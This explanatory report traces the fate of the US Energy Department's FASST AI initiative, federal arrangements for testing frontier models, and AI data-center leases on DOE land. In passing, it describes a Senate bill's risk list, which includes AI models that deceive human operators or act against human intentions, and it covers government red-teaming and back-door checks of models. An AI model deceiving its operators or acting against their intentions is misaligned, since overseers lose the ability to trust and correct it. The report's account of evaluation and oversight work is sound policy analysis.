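# What became of FASST, the US Energy Department's AI initiative, under the second Trump administration

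## What FASST proposed and how it ended

The US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) initiative in 2024. DOE wanted to build large AI systems for science at its national laboratories and, by building them, give the federal government its own expertise in AI safety. Congress never passed the bill to authorize it. The name fell out of use after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that November he ordered the Genesis Mission, a new DOE-led program to speed up science with AI.

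### The department and its laboratories

Besides its energy work, DOE is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Wu and Smith (2026) also describe the department as a key funder of basic science and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing. It oversees 17 national laboratories, some dating from the Manhattan Project. They employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the bill meant to put FASST into law.

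The laboratories have some of the fastest computers in the world. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory named three: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan, then due at Lawrence Livermore (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research, Application*, 2025). All are exascale machines, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Oak Ridge had already worked with Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD on software to train a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier.

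They also have data that nobody else has. DOE runs 34 user facilities, large research installations open to outside scientists, which produce huge volumes of measurements. NNSA holds the records of the nuclear weapons program, and no private company could train a model on most of them. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies and spoke for FASST at the hearing, called DOE "a capability organization". She said the National Science Foundation mainly trains people and funds university researchers, while DOE builds big machines and assembles big teams.

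### Four pillars

Stevens (2024), in slides for DOE's science advisers, traced FASST to laboratory planning that began in 2019 and involved more than 1,300 researchers. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced the initiative on May 7, 2024. He asked the audience to imagine a model that handles physics and chemistry as ChatGPT handles English, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. DOE released a roadmap on July 16 and promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" in its press release, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024). It then issued a request for information, seeking public comment on how to carry out the roadmap, with replies due on November 11. Fu was still calling FASST "proposed" in September, and it never got past the proposal stage.

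In the request for information, the Department of Energy divided the plan into four pillars.

The first was AI-ready data. Experimental results sit in many formats at many laboratories, and someone must collect, clean and label them before a model can learn from them. DOE meant to do this for both classified and unclassified data, and asked respondents which kinds it should prepare first.

Computing was the second: new supercomputers designed for AI, using less energy for the same work, and agreements with vendors to develop them.

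Under the third pillar, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", DOE would use scientific data to train foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt to particular jobs. Fu told Axios that these models would work in the language of biology, chemistry or physics, rather than plan holidays or help with essays. They would be used on problems in which private companies had no reason to invest.

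The last part of FASST was applications, and DOE's examples included battery materials, the electric grid and fusion. Axios also listed modernizing the nuclear stockpile. One modest proof of concept already existed, a battery material designed with Microsoft that uses 70% less lithium.

### The safety promise

On the third pillar, the Department of Energy (2024) argued in slides from September 2024 that developing frontier-scale models would give insight into how AI systems behave at scale, and so make it possible to "predict and manage emergent behaviors". These are abilities or failures that appear in a large model although its makers did not train for them and saw no sign of them in smaller versions. DOE was thus claiming only that safety knowledge would come as a by-product of building the models. People who train very large models, and can inspect them and rerun the training, learn things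 about them that an outside tester with access only to the finished product does not.

FASST's other main promise was to support AI governance. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing who summarized DOE's fact sheet, listed governance among the five promised outcomes and thought it the most compelling. The government would have technical expertise independent of the AI companies, and people writing standards or regulations could draw on it.

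Neither half was a testing service for commercial models. NNSA was already doing some of that testing independently of FASST. Axios reported in May 2024 that the agency had been evaluating and "red-teaming" models (attacking them on purpose to find weak points) under President Biden's executive order on AI.

The senators went further than DOE had. Joe Manchin, who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski announced their bill on July 10, 2024, in Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024). Besides FASST and at least eight AI research centers at the laboratories, it provided for an "AI risk program" to evaluate and mitigate the dangers of AI systems. The Secretary of Energy would have had to draw up a taxonomy of risks, including a model's ability to

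- help generate nuclear weapons information, or chemical and biological threats;
- help write malware that endangers critical infrastructure;
- deceive a human operator;
- act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions.

A later version added vulnerability to data tampering and a catch-all for unforeseen risks. The bill also called for research on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems behave as people intend. Manchin told the September hearing that the laboratories would "verify the safety of new large language models". But the bill did not require companies to hand over their models, so the laboratories could have tested only models that developers chose to share, publicly available models and models they had built themselves. The safety promise never took a more concrete form than this bill.

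### The money

Press reports put the cost of FASST at $12 billion over five years. The figure comes from Manchin and Murkowski's bill, which as introduced authorized $2.4 billion a year. Utility Dive reported the annual sum when the roadmap came out, and Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the initiative depended on Congress funding it.

An authorization only permits spending; Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation, and it often provides less than it authorized or nothing at all. When Manchin's committee reported the bill to the full Senate on November 21, 2024, it had replaced the whole text, removing the $2.4 billion authorization and a guarantee of at least $30 million a year for each research center. The new version authorized funds only for counterintelligence checks on foreign visitors to the laboratories. The $12 billion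 figure sometimes given for FASST comes from the original proposal, which its own sponsors had withdrawn within five months.

Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst, told Axios that the president's budget request of $455 million was a starting point and that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer whom the laboratories had briefed on their plans recalled talk of similar sums. In its reply to the request for information, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, cited an estimate by Rick Stevens of Argonne that FASST would also need about 2,000 more staff to develop and evaluate models. DOE instead had a major loss of staff in 2025, according to Wu and Smith.

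The Senate never voted on the bill. The last action listed in *Department of Energy AI Act*, a page on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on November 21. The bill expired with that Congress in early January 2025, when Manchin also left the Senate. Lockwood had written in November that FASST had no schedule because it had no funding. In March 2025 Congress funded the rest of the fiscal year with a full-year continuing resolution, covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2025). Such a law mostly continues the previous year's spending and is poorly suited to funding new programs. There is no known appropriation to FASST by name, but a spending bill or committee report could have mentioned it.

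### After January 2025

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. A new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed within days; Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) counts it among the steps that came before Genesis. The revocation did not cancel FASST, which was never based on Order 14110, but it removed the presidential instruction behind DOE's safety work. Section 4.1(b) of that order had directed the Secretary of Energy to lead on testbeds, national security protections and the assessment of AI applications, according to the Senate bill's findings.

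Fu's old office, the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, outlasted the initiative it had promoted. In October 2025 it was still helping to write the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), published in the same month as the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). The office's director served as secretary to the AI Governance Board, the department's main forum on AI, which the Deputy Secretary chaired. The compliance plan manages risk through a checklist for spotting "high-impact" uses of AI, minimum safeguards for those uses, and a power to shut down any that cannot meet them. These measures apply to the AI that DOE itself uses and do not extend to predicting how frontier models will behave.

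Meanwhile a second AI office had appeared. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, an undated web page online by November 2025, gives the office's mission as setting up a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". Ritankar Das, founder of a company that built AI businesses, led the work as chief technology officer. His staff included former Waymo and DeepMind engineers. The page looks unfinished, with contact details for "The Office of Placeholder" at an address in the department's renewable energy office. It names four people and gives no budget, location or opening date for the laboratory.

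The case for the SSI Lab is similar to the case for FASST. On the page, DOE staff cite the department's support for the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that started collecting protein structures in 1971. Fifty years later, the archive made possible AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They argue that the government should now collect data with the same patience for other sciences. The office's four pillars correspond to FASST's as follows.

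| FASST pillar (2024) | Nearest pillar of the AI and Technology Office | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ready data | Data aggregation across the 17 laboratories | Small; adds software to gather results as experiments run |
| Frontier-scale computing | None | No computing pillar |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy models | Open-source foundation models | Keeps the models, omits the safety aims |
| AI applications | Self-driving laboratories | One way of producing new data in place of a broad range of uses |
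| None (partnerships were a means) | Industry partnerships | Sharing data and writing papers with leading AI companies becomes an aim |

The Senate bill had already listed self-driving laboratories, in which software picks the next experiment and robots carry it out, among its shared resources. The missing computing pillar may mean little, since other parts of DOE buy the supercomputers. The third row matters more. Under the bill, DOE was to develop ways to ensure that open-science models were released "responsibly, securely, and in the national interest". The new office also planned to release models openly, but its page doesn't mention testing them first, emergent behavior or advice to regulators. Although a short web page can't show much of the staff's daily work, it is decent evidence of what they thought worth advertising. In 2024, DOE had put "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the title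 of a pillar.

On November 20, 2025, DOE announced a reorganization that included two changes affecting AI, both under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former IBM executive. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, reported that the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies had become the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, and that Gil would also oversee a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) wrote that the new office would lead and coordinate DOE's work on advanced supercomputers and AI.

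It is less clear which offices inherited which duties. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that the AI and quantum office might take over some functions of Fu's old office, and DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions. The Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) confirms the renaming but does not assign the AI duties to anyone. Its lists of offices to keep, rename, merge or abolish omit the AI and Technology Office, so the SSI Lab may have moved to Gil's new office, continued elsewhere or lapsed.

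DOE appears never to have announced the end of FASST. It had little need to, since there was no statute to repeal and no budget line to close. The statement that Genesis "replaced" FASST comes from commentators. Lockwood's page now opens with a notice to that effect and calls the rest of the article historic. Officials have been vaguer. In a December 2025 statement, Gil described the Genesis order as recognition of "the foundational work DOE has already accomplished in AI" (Department of Energy, 2025), which could refer to FASST or to the years of laboratory research before it. The label "AI for science" remained in use. AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) applied it to FASST in June 2024, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) used it when announcing more than $320 million for Genesis.

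## The AI Action Plan and who tests frontier models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, four months before Trump ordered the Genesis Mission. The plan mentions DOE throughout, usually as one of several agencies sharing a task, but its policy text never mentions FASST.

The plan consists of advice to federal agencies, and most topics end with a list of "Recommended Policy Actions" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The editors of AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, label their copy "enacted", which could mislead, since Congress never voted on the plan and it came with no money. Where the plan recommends that DOE "invest" in something, DOE has to pay for it from existing funds or ask Congress for more.

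Most of the work on testing AI models went to the Commerce Department rather than the Energy Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of Commerce's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until Commerce renamed it in June 2025.

### DOE's share of the plan

These are the recommendations closest to what FASST had covered:

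| Recommendation | Who shares the work with DOE |
|---|---|
| Build automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely | National Science Foundation (NSF), NIST, companies, research institutions |
| Set up secure computing for work on restricted federal data | NSF |
| Build testbeds for trying out AI systems in real-world settings | NSF |
| Develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI | NIST, NSF, other science agencies |
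| Hold a hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF, academics |
| Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Intelligence agencies, CAISI, White House offices |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, Defense, intelligence agencies |
| Expand AI research training at the national laboratories | Nobody; DOE leads |

The training program for students and educators is the only action in the plan that DOE leads alone. DOE also has minor roles in export controls and environmental permitting. The plan's recommendation to open federal land to data centers later became a separate DOE program.

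The AI Action Plan largely keeps FASST's data pillar. The White House wants the United States to have the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets, and DOE would help by giving researchers controlled access to data that the government cannot publish openly. The automated laboratories continue part of the applications pillar. But the White House left out FASST's central proposal, that DOE should train very large scientific models of its own, which was also expected to improve knowledge about safety.

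Under Biden, DOE's testbeds went together with tools for detecting dangerous abilities in AI models. The Action Plan instead describes testbeds as places where researchers "prototype new AI systems and translate them to the market", with agriculture, transportation and health care as examples. Such a testbed could show that a crop-monitoring system fails in bad weather, but it would be little help in finding out whether a chatbot can explain how to enrich uranium.

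The hackathon is closer to model evaluation, since participants would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security vulnerabilities and "use control". But five agencies and their academic partners share the event, and the White House did not say which agency would organize it.

### The passage on national security risks

A separate passage near the end of the White House's plan deals with the danger that models could aid cyberattacks, introduce new security vulnerabilities, or help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Part of the plan's reasoning is that American models are the most capable, so the dangers found in them show what foreign adversaries will soon have.

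The AI Action Plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, with help from "other agencies with relevant expertise" in weapons and cyber risks. CAISI should also work with national security agencies to check adversaries' AI systems for back doors and other malicious behavior. The plan calls on agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and on CAISI, the national security agencies and "relevant research institutions" to build a set of evaluations and keep it current.

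DOE is named only under recruitment, but this doesn't show that the White House meant to exclude it from testing. No civilian body knows more about nuclear weapons than NNSA, and the laboratories are plainly relevant research institutions. The recruitment is also meant to let the government "continue to offer cutting-edge evaluations", which suggests that DOE is expected to do some of them. But because DOE's role is only implied, CAISI can decide when to ask for its help, and DOE has no evaluation task of its own to budget for or report on.

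The Action Plan also leaves DOE out of the program it recommends for research on how models work. The White House observed that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes its behavior hard to predict. FASST was supposed to help with this problem. The plan instead recommends a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and NSF as partners, to study interpretability (what goes on inside a model), ways to control AI systems, and ways to make them resist inputs designed to fool them.

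### What DOE had to do before 2025

Biden gave DOE explicit evaluation duties in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The Secretary of Energy had 270 days to make a plan for AI testbeds and evaluation tools and to carry it out as far as funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop guardrails against them.

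NSM-25, a national security memorandum of October 2024, was more specific. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and told it to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy". But he excluded nuclear risk from the institute's remit and told DOE to lead on it. NNSA had 120 days to start developing the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. This would include automated tests, a way for experts to probe models by hand, and a secure way to transfer companies' models to the test facilities. DOE also had to set up a pilot project for classified tests of chemical and biological risks.

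In November 2024 the institute launched and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which agencies could pool their experts and testing methods. Members included DOE and ten DOE laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

The Commerce Department was already the main tester of frontier models when Trump took office, and the Action Plan's arrangement, with CAISI leading and expert agencies helping, is close to how TRAINS worked. The real change for DOE was in nuclear risk, which Biden had reserved for DOE but the White House now listed with the other weapons risks that CAISI was to lead on.

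These duties ended at different times. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day, which ended DOE's general duty to build evaluation tools. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after that, until Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum "an outdated document" that had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". An action plan cannot repeal a presidential memorandum, so for most of a year DOE still formally led the testing of models for nuclear risks while the White House was recommending that CAISI lead all the testing.

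The new memorandum gives DOE a different role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Secretary of Energy is to work with industry, alongside defense and intelligence officials, on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. The agencies may share information, give technical support and carry out "joint testing". That could include model evaluation, but the main purpose is to protect AI systems from attack and theft. The research service's summary of the memorandum does not mention testing models for nuclear risks.

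### The work that continued

DOE continued some model evaluation regardless, and described it in its October 2025 AI strategy. That document is mostly about using AI within the department, for work ranging from project management to warhead design. Part of the strategy rests on a statute, which is firmer backing than the Action Plan. Section 50404 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law passed in July 2025, directs DOE to have its laboratories structure and clean scientific data for AI. No comparable statute covers model evaluation.

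NNSA had by then developed a red-teaming capability for nuclear risk, in which staff try to find out how a model could help a terrorist group, or a country without nuclear weapons, start or advance a weapons program. NNSA was also investing in the mathematics of verifying AI-generated results, and had published a "Trust Calibration Maturity Model" for judging how reliable AI systems are when a mistake could be disastrous.

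Another entry in the strategy recalls FASST more directly. DOE is developing multimodal foundation models, which can combine text with images and other data, for use in secure settings to counter nuclear proliferation. DOE calls these models "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models", meaning models that companies own. It does not explain how they would help assess these risks, but the claim resembles the safety argument for FASST.

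The AI Assurance Testbed at Lawrence Livermore belongs to DOE's office for cybersecurity and energy emergencies, which focuses on the security of the energy system. Staff test AI models for vulnerabilities, resistance to deliberate attack and suitability for critical energy applications, so that engineers can design secure AI for the electric grid. The results would help a utility decide whether to let a model help run its control room, but the tests do not assess whether the model could help someone build a bomb.

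The strategy's entries on the testbed and red-teaming include no list of models tested and no results. Better evidence that the nuclear work produced something usable comes from outside the department. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the national laboratories to develop a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A student asking about reactor physics can sound much like someone with worse intentions, and the knowledge needed to tell them apart is often classified. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and the company used the list to build and test the classifier. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and had already begun using the classifier on conversations with its Claude models.

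This partnership began in 2024 and continued after the change of administration. It needed no new legal power because Anthropic took part voluntarily. The arrangement works well with a company that wants the help, but the government cannot use it to compel an unwilling company to take part.

### The division of labor in 2026

Trump changed the government's testing arrangements again on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government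 access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order does not name DOE, which could still take part as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". Trump ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

It is hard to tell how the system works in practice because, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports, the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short, and noted that the order relies on existing funds. It also reported that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

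In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA would both set the standard and judge whether a model met it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposed using federally funded research centers as independent assessors and suggested four, including MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. None of the four was a DOE laboratory, though most DOE laboratories have the same legal status. Liu had a practical reason for the choice, since the suggested centers already work with the agencies running the tests, but the omission still shows how peripheral DOE had become to this debate.

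CAISI kept working on weapons risks. In October 2026 it and its partner, the company Scale AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. The government chose the subject, chemistry, which was also one of the areas where Biden had told DOE to develop evaluation tools.

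By then CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change came soon after Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

DOE and NIST signed a memorandum of understanding in 2026, but it was about science. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) reported that it would combine the two agencies' AI expertise in fields including quantum science, as part of the Genesis Mission. NIST (2026) announced that its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure would carry out two of the efforts. DOE and CAISI have not announced an accompanying agreement on testing frontier models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported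 that NIST had also started a separate program in July to grade AI models on data that only NIST holds.

### Was evaluation weakened or strengthened?

A supporter of the Action Plan could point out that developers need to know whom to contact to have a model tested. With CAISI in the lead, a developer can hand over its model once, under one set of confidentiality terms, and CAISI can bring in the nuclear or biological experts. The White House also strongly endorsed CAISI, which had just dropped "safety" from its name, by giving it a good deal of other work, including guidance for agencies that run their own evaluations and meetings at least twice a year to compare methods.

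That argument was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. Within a year, Trump had put the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency in charge of the classified cyber tests, with NIST in a consulting role. That may be sensible, since the NSA knows more about hacking than anyone at Commerce. The same reasoning supports letting NNSA lead on nuclear risk, but the White House did not apply it there.

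The opposing view, that the administration moved evaluation away from DOE and narrowed it to national security, is only partly right about the move, because Commerce already had the larger role under Biden. DOE lost its reserved lead on nuclear risk and its written orders to build evaluation tools, but NNSA's red-teaming and the Livermore testbed were still running in October 2025.

The charge of narrowing has more merit. The Congressional Research Service saw an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. NSM-25 had told the AI Safety Institute to test for autonomy, and FASST's Senate bill covered models that deceive their operators or act against human intentions. The Action Plan's passage on evaluation mentions none of these, although DARPA's program on interpretability and control could address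 some of them. DOE's own mandate narrowed less than this might suggest, because Order 14110 had directed the department toward weapons, infrastructure and energy threats from the start. DOE's broader safety ambitions were in FASST.

### A bill to put DOE in charge

In contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025, would create an Advanced AI Evaluation Program at DOE. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and give DOE information on request, and could not release a model without complying. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

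DOE would test for loss of control as well as for misuse by adversaries, and would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. This is much stronger than the FASST bill, which left participation voluntary. DOE has some obvious advantages for this work, including classified computing and scientists who understand weapons. But it would need many more people who understand frontier models, and it had just lost a large number of staff.

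The bill had not become law by July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory testing before release as an option Congress might consider.

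## Commercial AI data centers on Energy Department land

DOE has large tracts of land around its laboratories and old nuclear plants, some of it with good grid connections. Since April 2025 it has been trying to lease some of this land to companies that would build AI data centers. The leasing program has little in common with FASST, but for the first half of 2025 a presidential order made model evaluation a condition of such leases.

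### How the program works

DOE chooses a site and asks companies for proposals. It judges them on how ready the technology is, the applicant's finances and the plans for getting permits, then picks a developer to negotiate with. A lease follows only if the negotiations succeed and the project gets its permits and other federal approvals.

The developer pays for the project. For the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, NNSA wanted companies to design, finance, build, own and operate the data center and its power supply, and to dismantle them at the end. A developer may rent the finished buildings to an AI company, as is planned in Ohio.

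Under FASST's computing pillar, DOE would have acquired supercomputers for public research, whereas it only leases land for the commercial data centers. The laboratories' new supercomputers are separate from these projects. DOE expects one data center project in Kentucky to bring in more than $100 billion of private money, over eight times the $12 billion first proposed for FASST.

### The conditions in Biden's order

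Biden started the policy on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, with Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order required DOE and the Defense Department each to find at least three sites, if possible, for data centers able to train frontier models. The departments were to invite bids by the end of March and announce winners by June 30. The data centers were meant to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

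The order tied the leases to both security and model evaluation. Developers would have had to

- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy);
- sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, so that it could help evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site for national security and other significant risks;
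- join the government in regular assessments of what the models developed there meant for national security;
- offer the government access to those models for national security work, on terms no worse than the market rate.

This was more binding than the voluntary testing described earlier, because a company that wanted the land would have had to agree to it. But the order set no standard that a model had to pass and gave the institute no power to stop a release. The two departments could also leave out terms they thought inconsistent with national security or the public interest.

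The evaluation condition also had a gap. It applied to companies with a contract with DOE or the Defense Department, so if a developer rented its building to an AI company, the developer would sign the memorandum while the AI company kept control of the models. The institute might then have had an agreement with a developer that had no models for it to evaluate.

Trump left Biden's order in force until July 23, 2025, when he revoked it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order aims to speed up permits, lighten environmental reviews and provide financial support for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. It directs DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites to developers, but it keeps none of Biden's lease conditions and has no provision on evaluating models or securing their weights.

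DOE's announced selection criteria do not include such terms. DOE could still put them in a lease, but it has not published one.

The loss was probably modest. DOE had not yet invited bids when Trump revoked the order, so no developer had accepted the conditions. A company that disliked them could also have built on private land. But the order was the only measure that would have used DOE's property to get models tested, and the administration did not replace it.

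### From 16 sites to four

DOE began its own search for sites while Biden's order was still in force. In April 2025 it published a list of 16 possible sites and asked for comments. According to NNSA, AI companies, data center and energy developers, and the public responded. The AI Action Plan, which included a recommendation on federal land, came out on July 23, the same day Trump issued his permitting order.

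A day later DOE chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site. The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) said DOE could select partners by the end of the year.

On September 8, 2025, DOE requested proposals for AI data centers at its Idaho site. Requests for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed later that month. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) listed deadlines from November 7 to December 5. DOE issued the request for Paducah on November 4, with offers due on January 30, 2026. It did not announce a developer for any of the four sites until July 2026.

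By then it had announced a fifth project, at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. This is how the five stood in early December 2026:

| Site | Land DOE offered | Developer | Lease of DOE land | Construction on DOE land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres in 10 tracts | Amentum, chosen to negotiate | None announced | None announced |
| Paducah | Up to 700 acres | Brookfield; NextEra for power | Unsigned in late August | None announced; completion expected in 2031 |
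| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres in two parcels | None; DOE is turning proposals down for now | None | None |
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Part of the former plant site | SB Energy, with OpenAI as main tenant | Unsigned in late August | Ceremony in March; early permit filings are for private land |

### Savannah River

The National Nuclear Security Administration is running the data center project at the Savannah River Site, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The agency was still assessing proposals at the end of January 2026, as Salem (2026) reported in *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed*.

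On July 20, NNSA (2026) announced that it had chosen Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease. Amentum would develop a 1-gigawatt data center on the site, along with about 2 gigawatts of generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear reactors later. A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to an industry rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

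NNSA wrote that the selection "does not constitute a final lease award", and that any agreement would depend on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. Since this is a nuclear site, those evaluations presumably concern the facility rather than the AI models. Amentum (2026) also described what the project would do "once finalized".

In its public plan, NNSA did not name an AI company that would use the data center, say what the land would cost, or give a date for the change from gas to nuclear power. The date matters because the gas plant could run for many years if the reactors are late. Under Biden's order, a developer would have needed enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. Gas would have counted only with equipment to capture at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

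### Kentucky, Ohio, Tennessee and Idaho

Paducah has the most detailed plan of the original four sites. Under a partnership that the Department of Energy (DOE) announced on July 29 in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra, a power company, would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. DOE had earlier told developers that the site would include advanced nuclear power, according to its slides, but the July announcement mentions only gas and batteries. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement.

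The Ohio project is much larger. SB Energy, part of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, says its partnership with DOE and the Commerce Department began in March 2026. It plans a 10-gigawatt campus, and OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years, as Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. The chipmaker Nvidia is to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Shillcock (2026) described a six-year construction plan in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*.

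It is unclear how much of this will stand on DOE land. The government owns the old plant, which is still undergoing a long cleanup of radioactive and other contamination. But Forster found that SB Energy's applications to fill streams and wetlands covered just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, where the company planned to build several data centers and power plants. It held options to buy that land and intended to start construction in October.

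Officials were still promoting the project that month, when Tim Walsh, the assistant energy secretary responsible for cleaning up old nuclear sites, visited Cincinnati to talk about what could be the world's largest data center (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). A term sheet dated November 18, which Pike County (2026) put out for public comment, describes up to 17 buildings "at and around" the old plant. It gives 2026 as the expected start of construction, which suggests that the main work had not started. The county also had no final agreement with SB Energy.

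The program has stalled at Oak Ridge. DOE received proposals and had planned to announce its choice in the first half of 2026, but Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reported in late August that DOE is turning them down for now. DOE spokesman Ben Williams told the paper that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, which is the best evidence that neither lease had been signed by then. He added that DOE had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge.

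Idaho offered by far the most land and was the first to ask for proposals. The Department of Energy appears not to have chosen a developer there. Its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) allowed further applications on a rolling basis after the November deadline, so the competition may still be open.

### Cost, water and local opposition

Opponents of data centers often worry that other customers will pay for new power lines and plants. DOE's main reply is the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. At Savannah River, NNSA says that on-site generation will help meet the project's needs without shifting costs to existing customers. At Paducah, DOE says that the new plant and batteries will supply more power than the campus needs and that the surplus will help lower bills.

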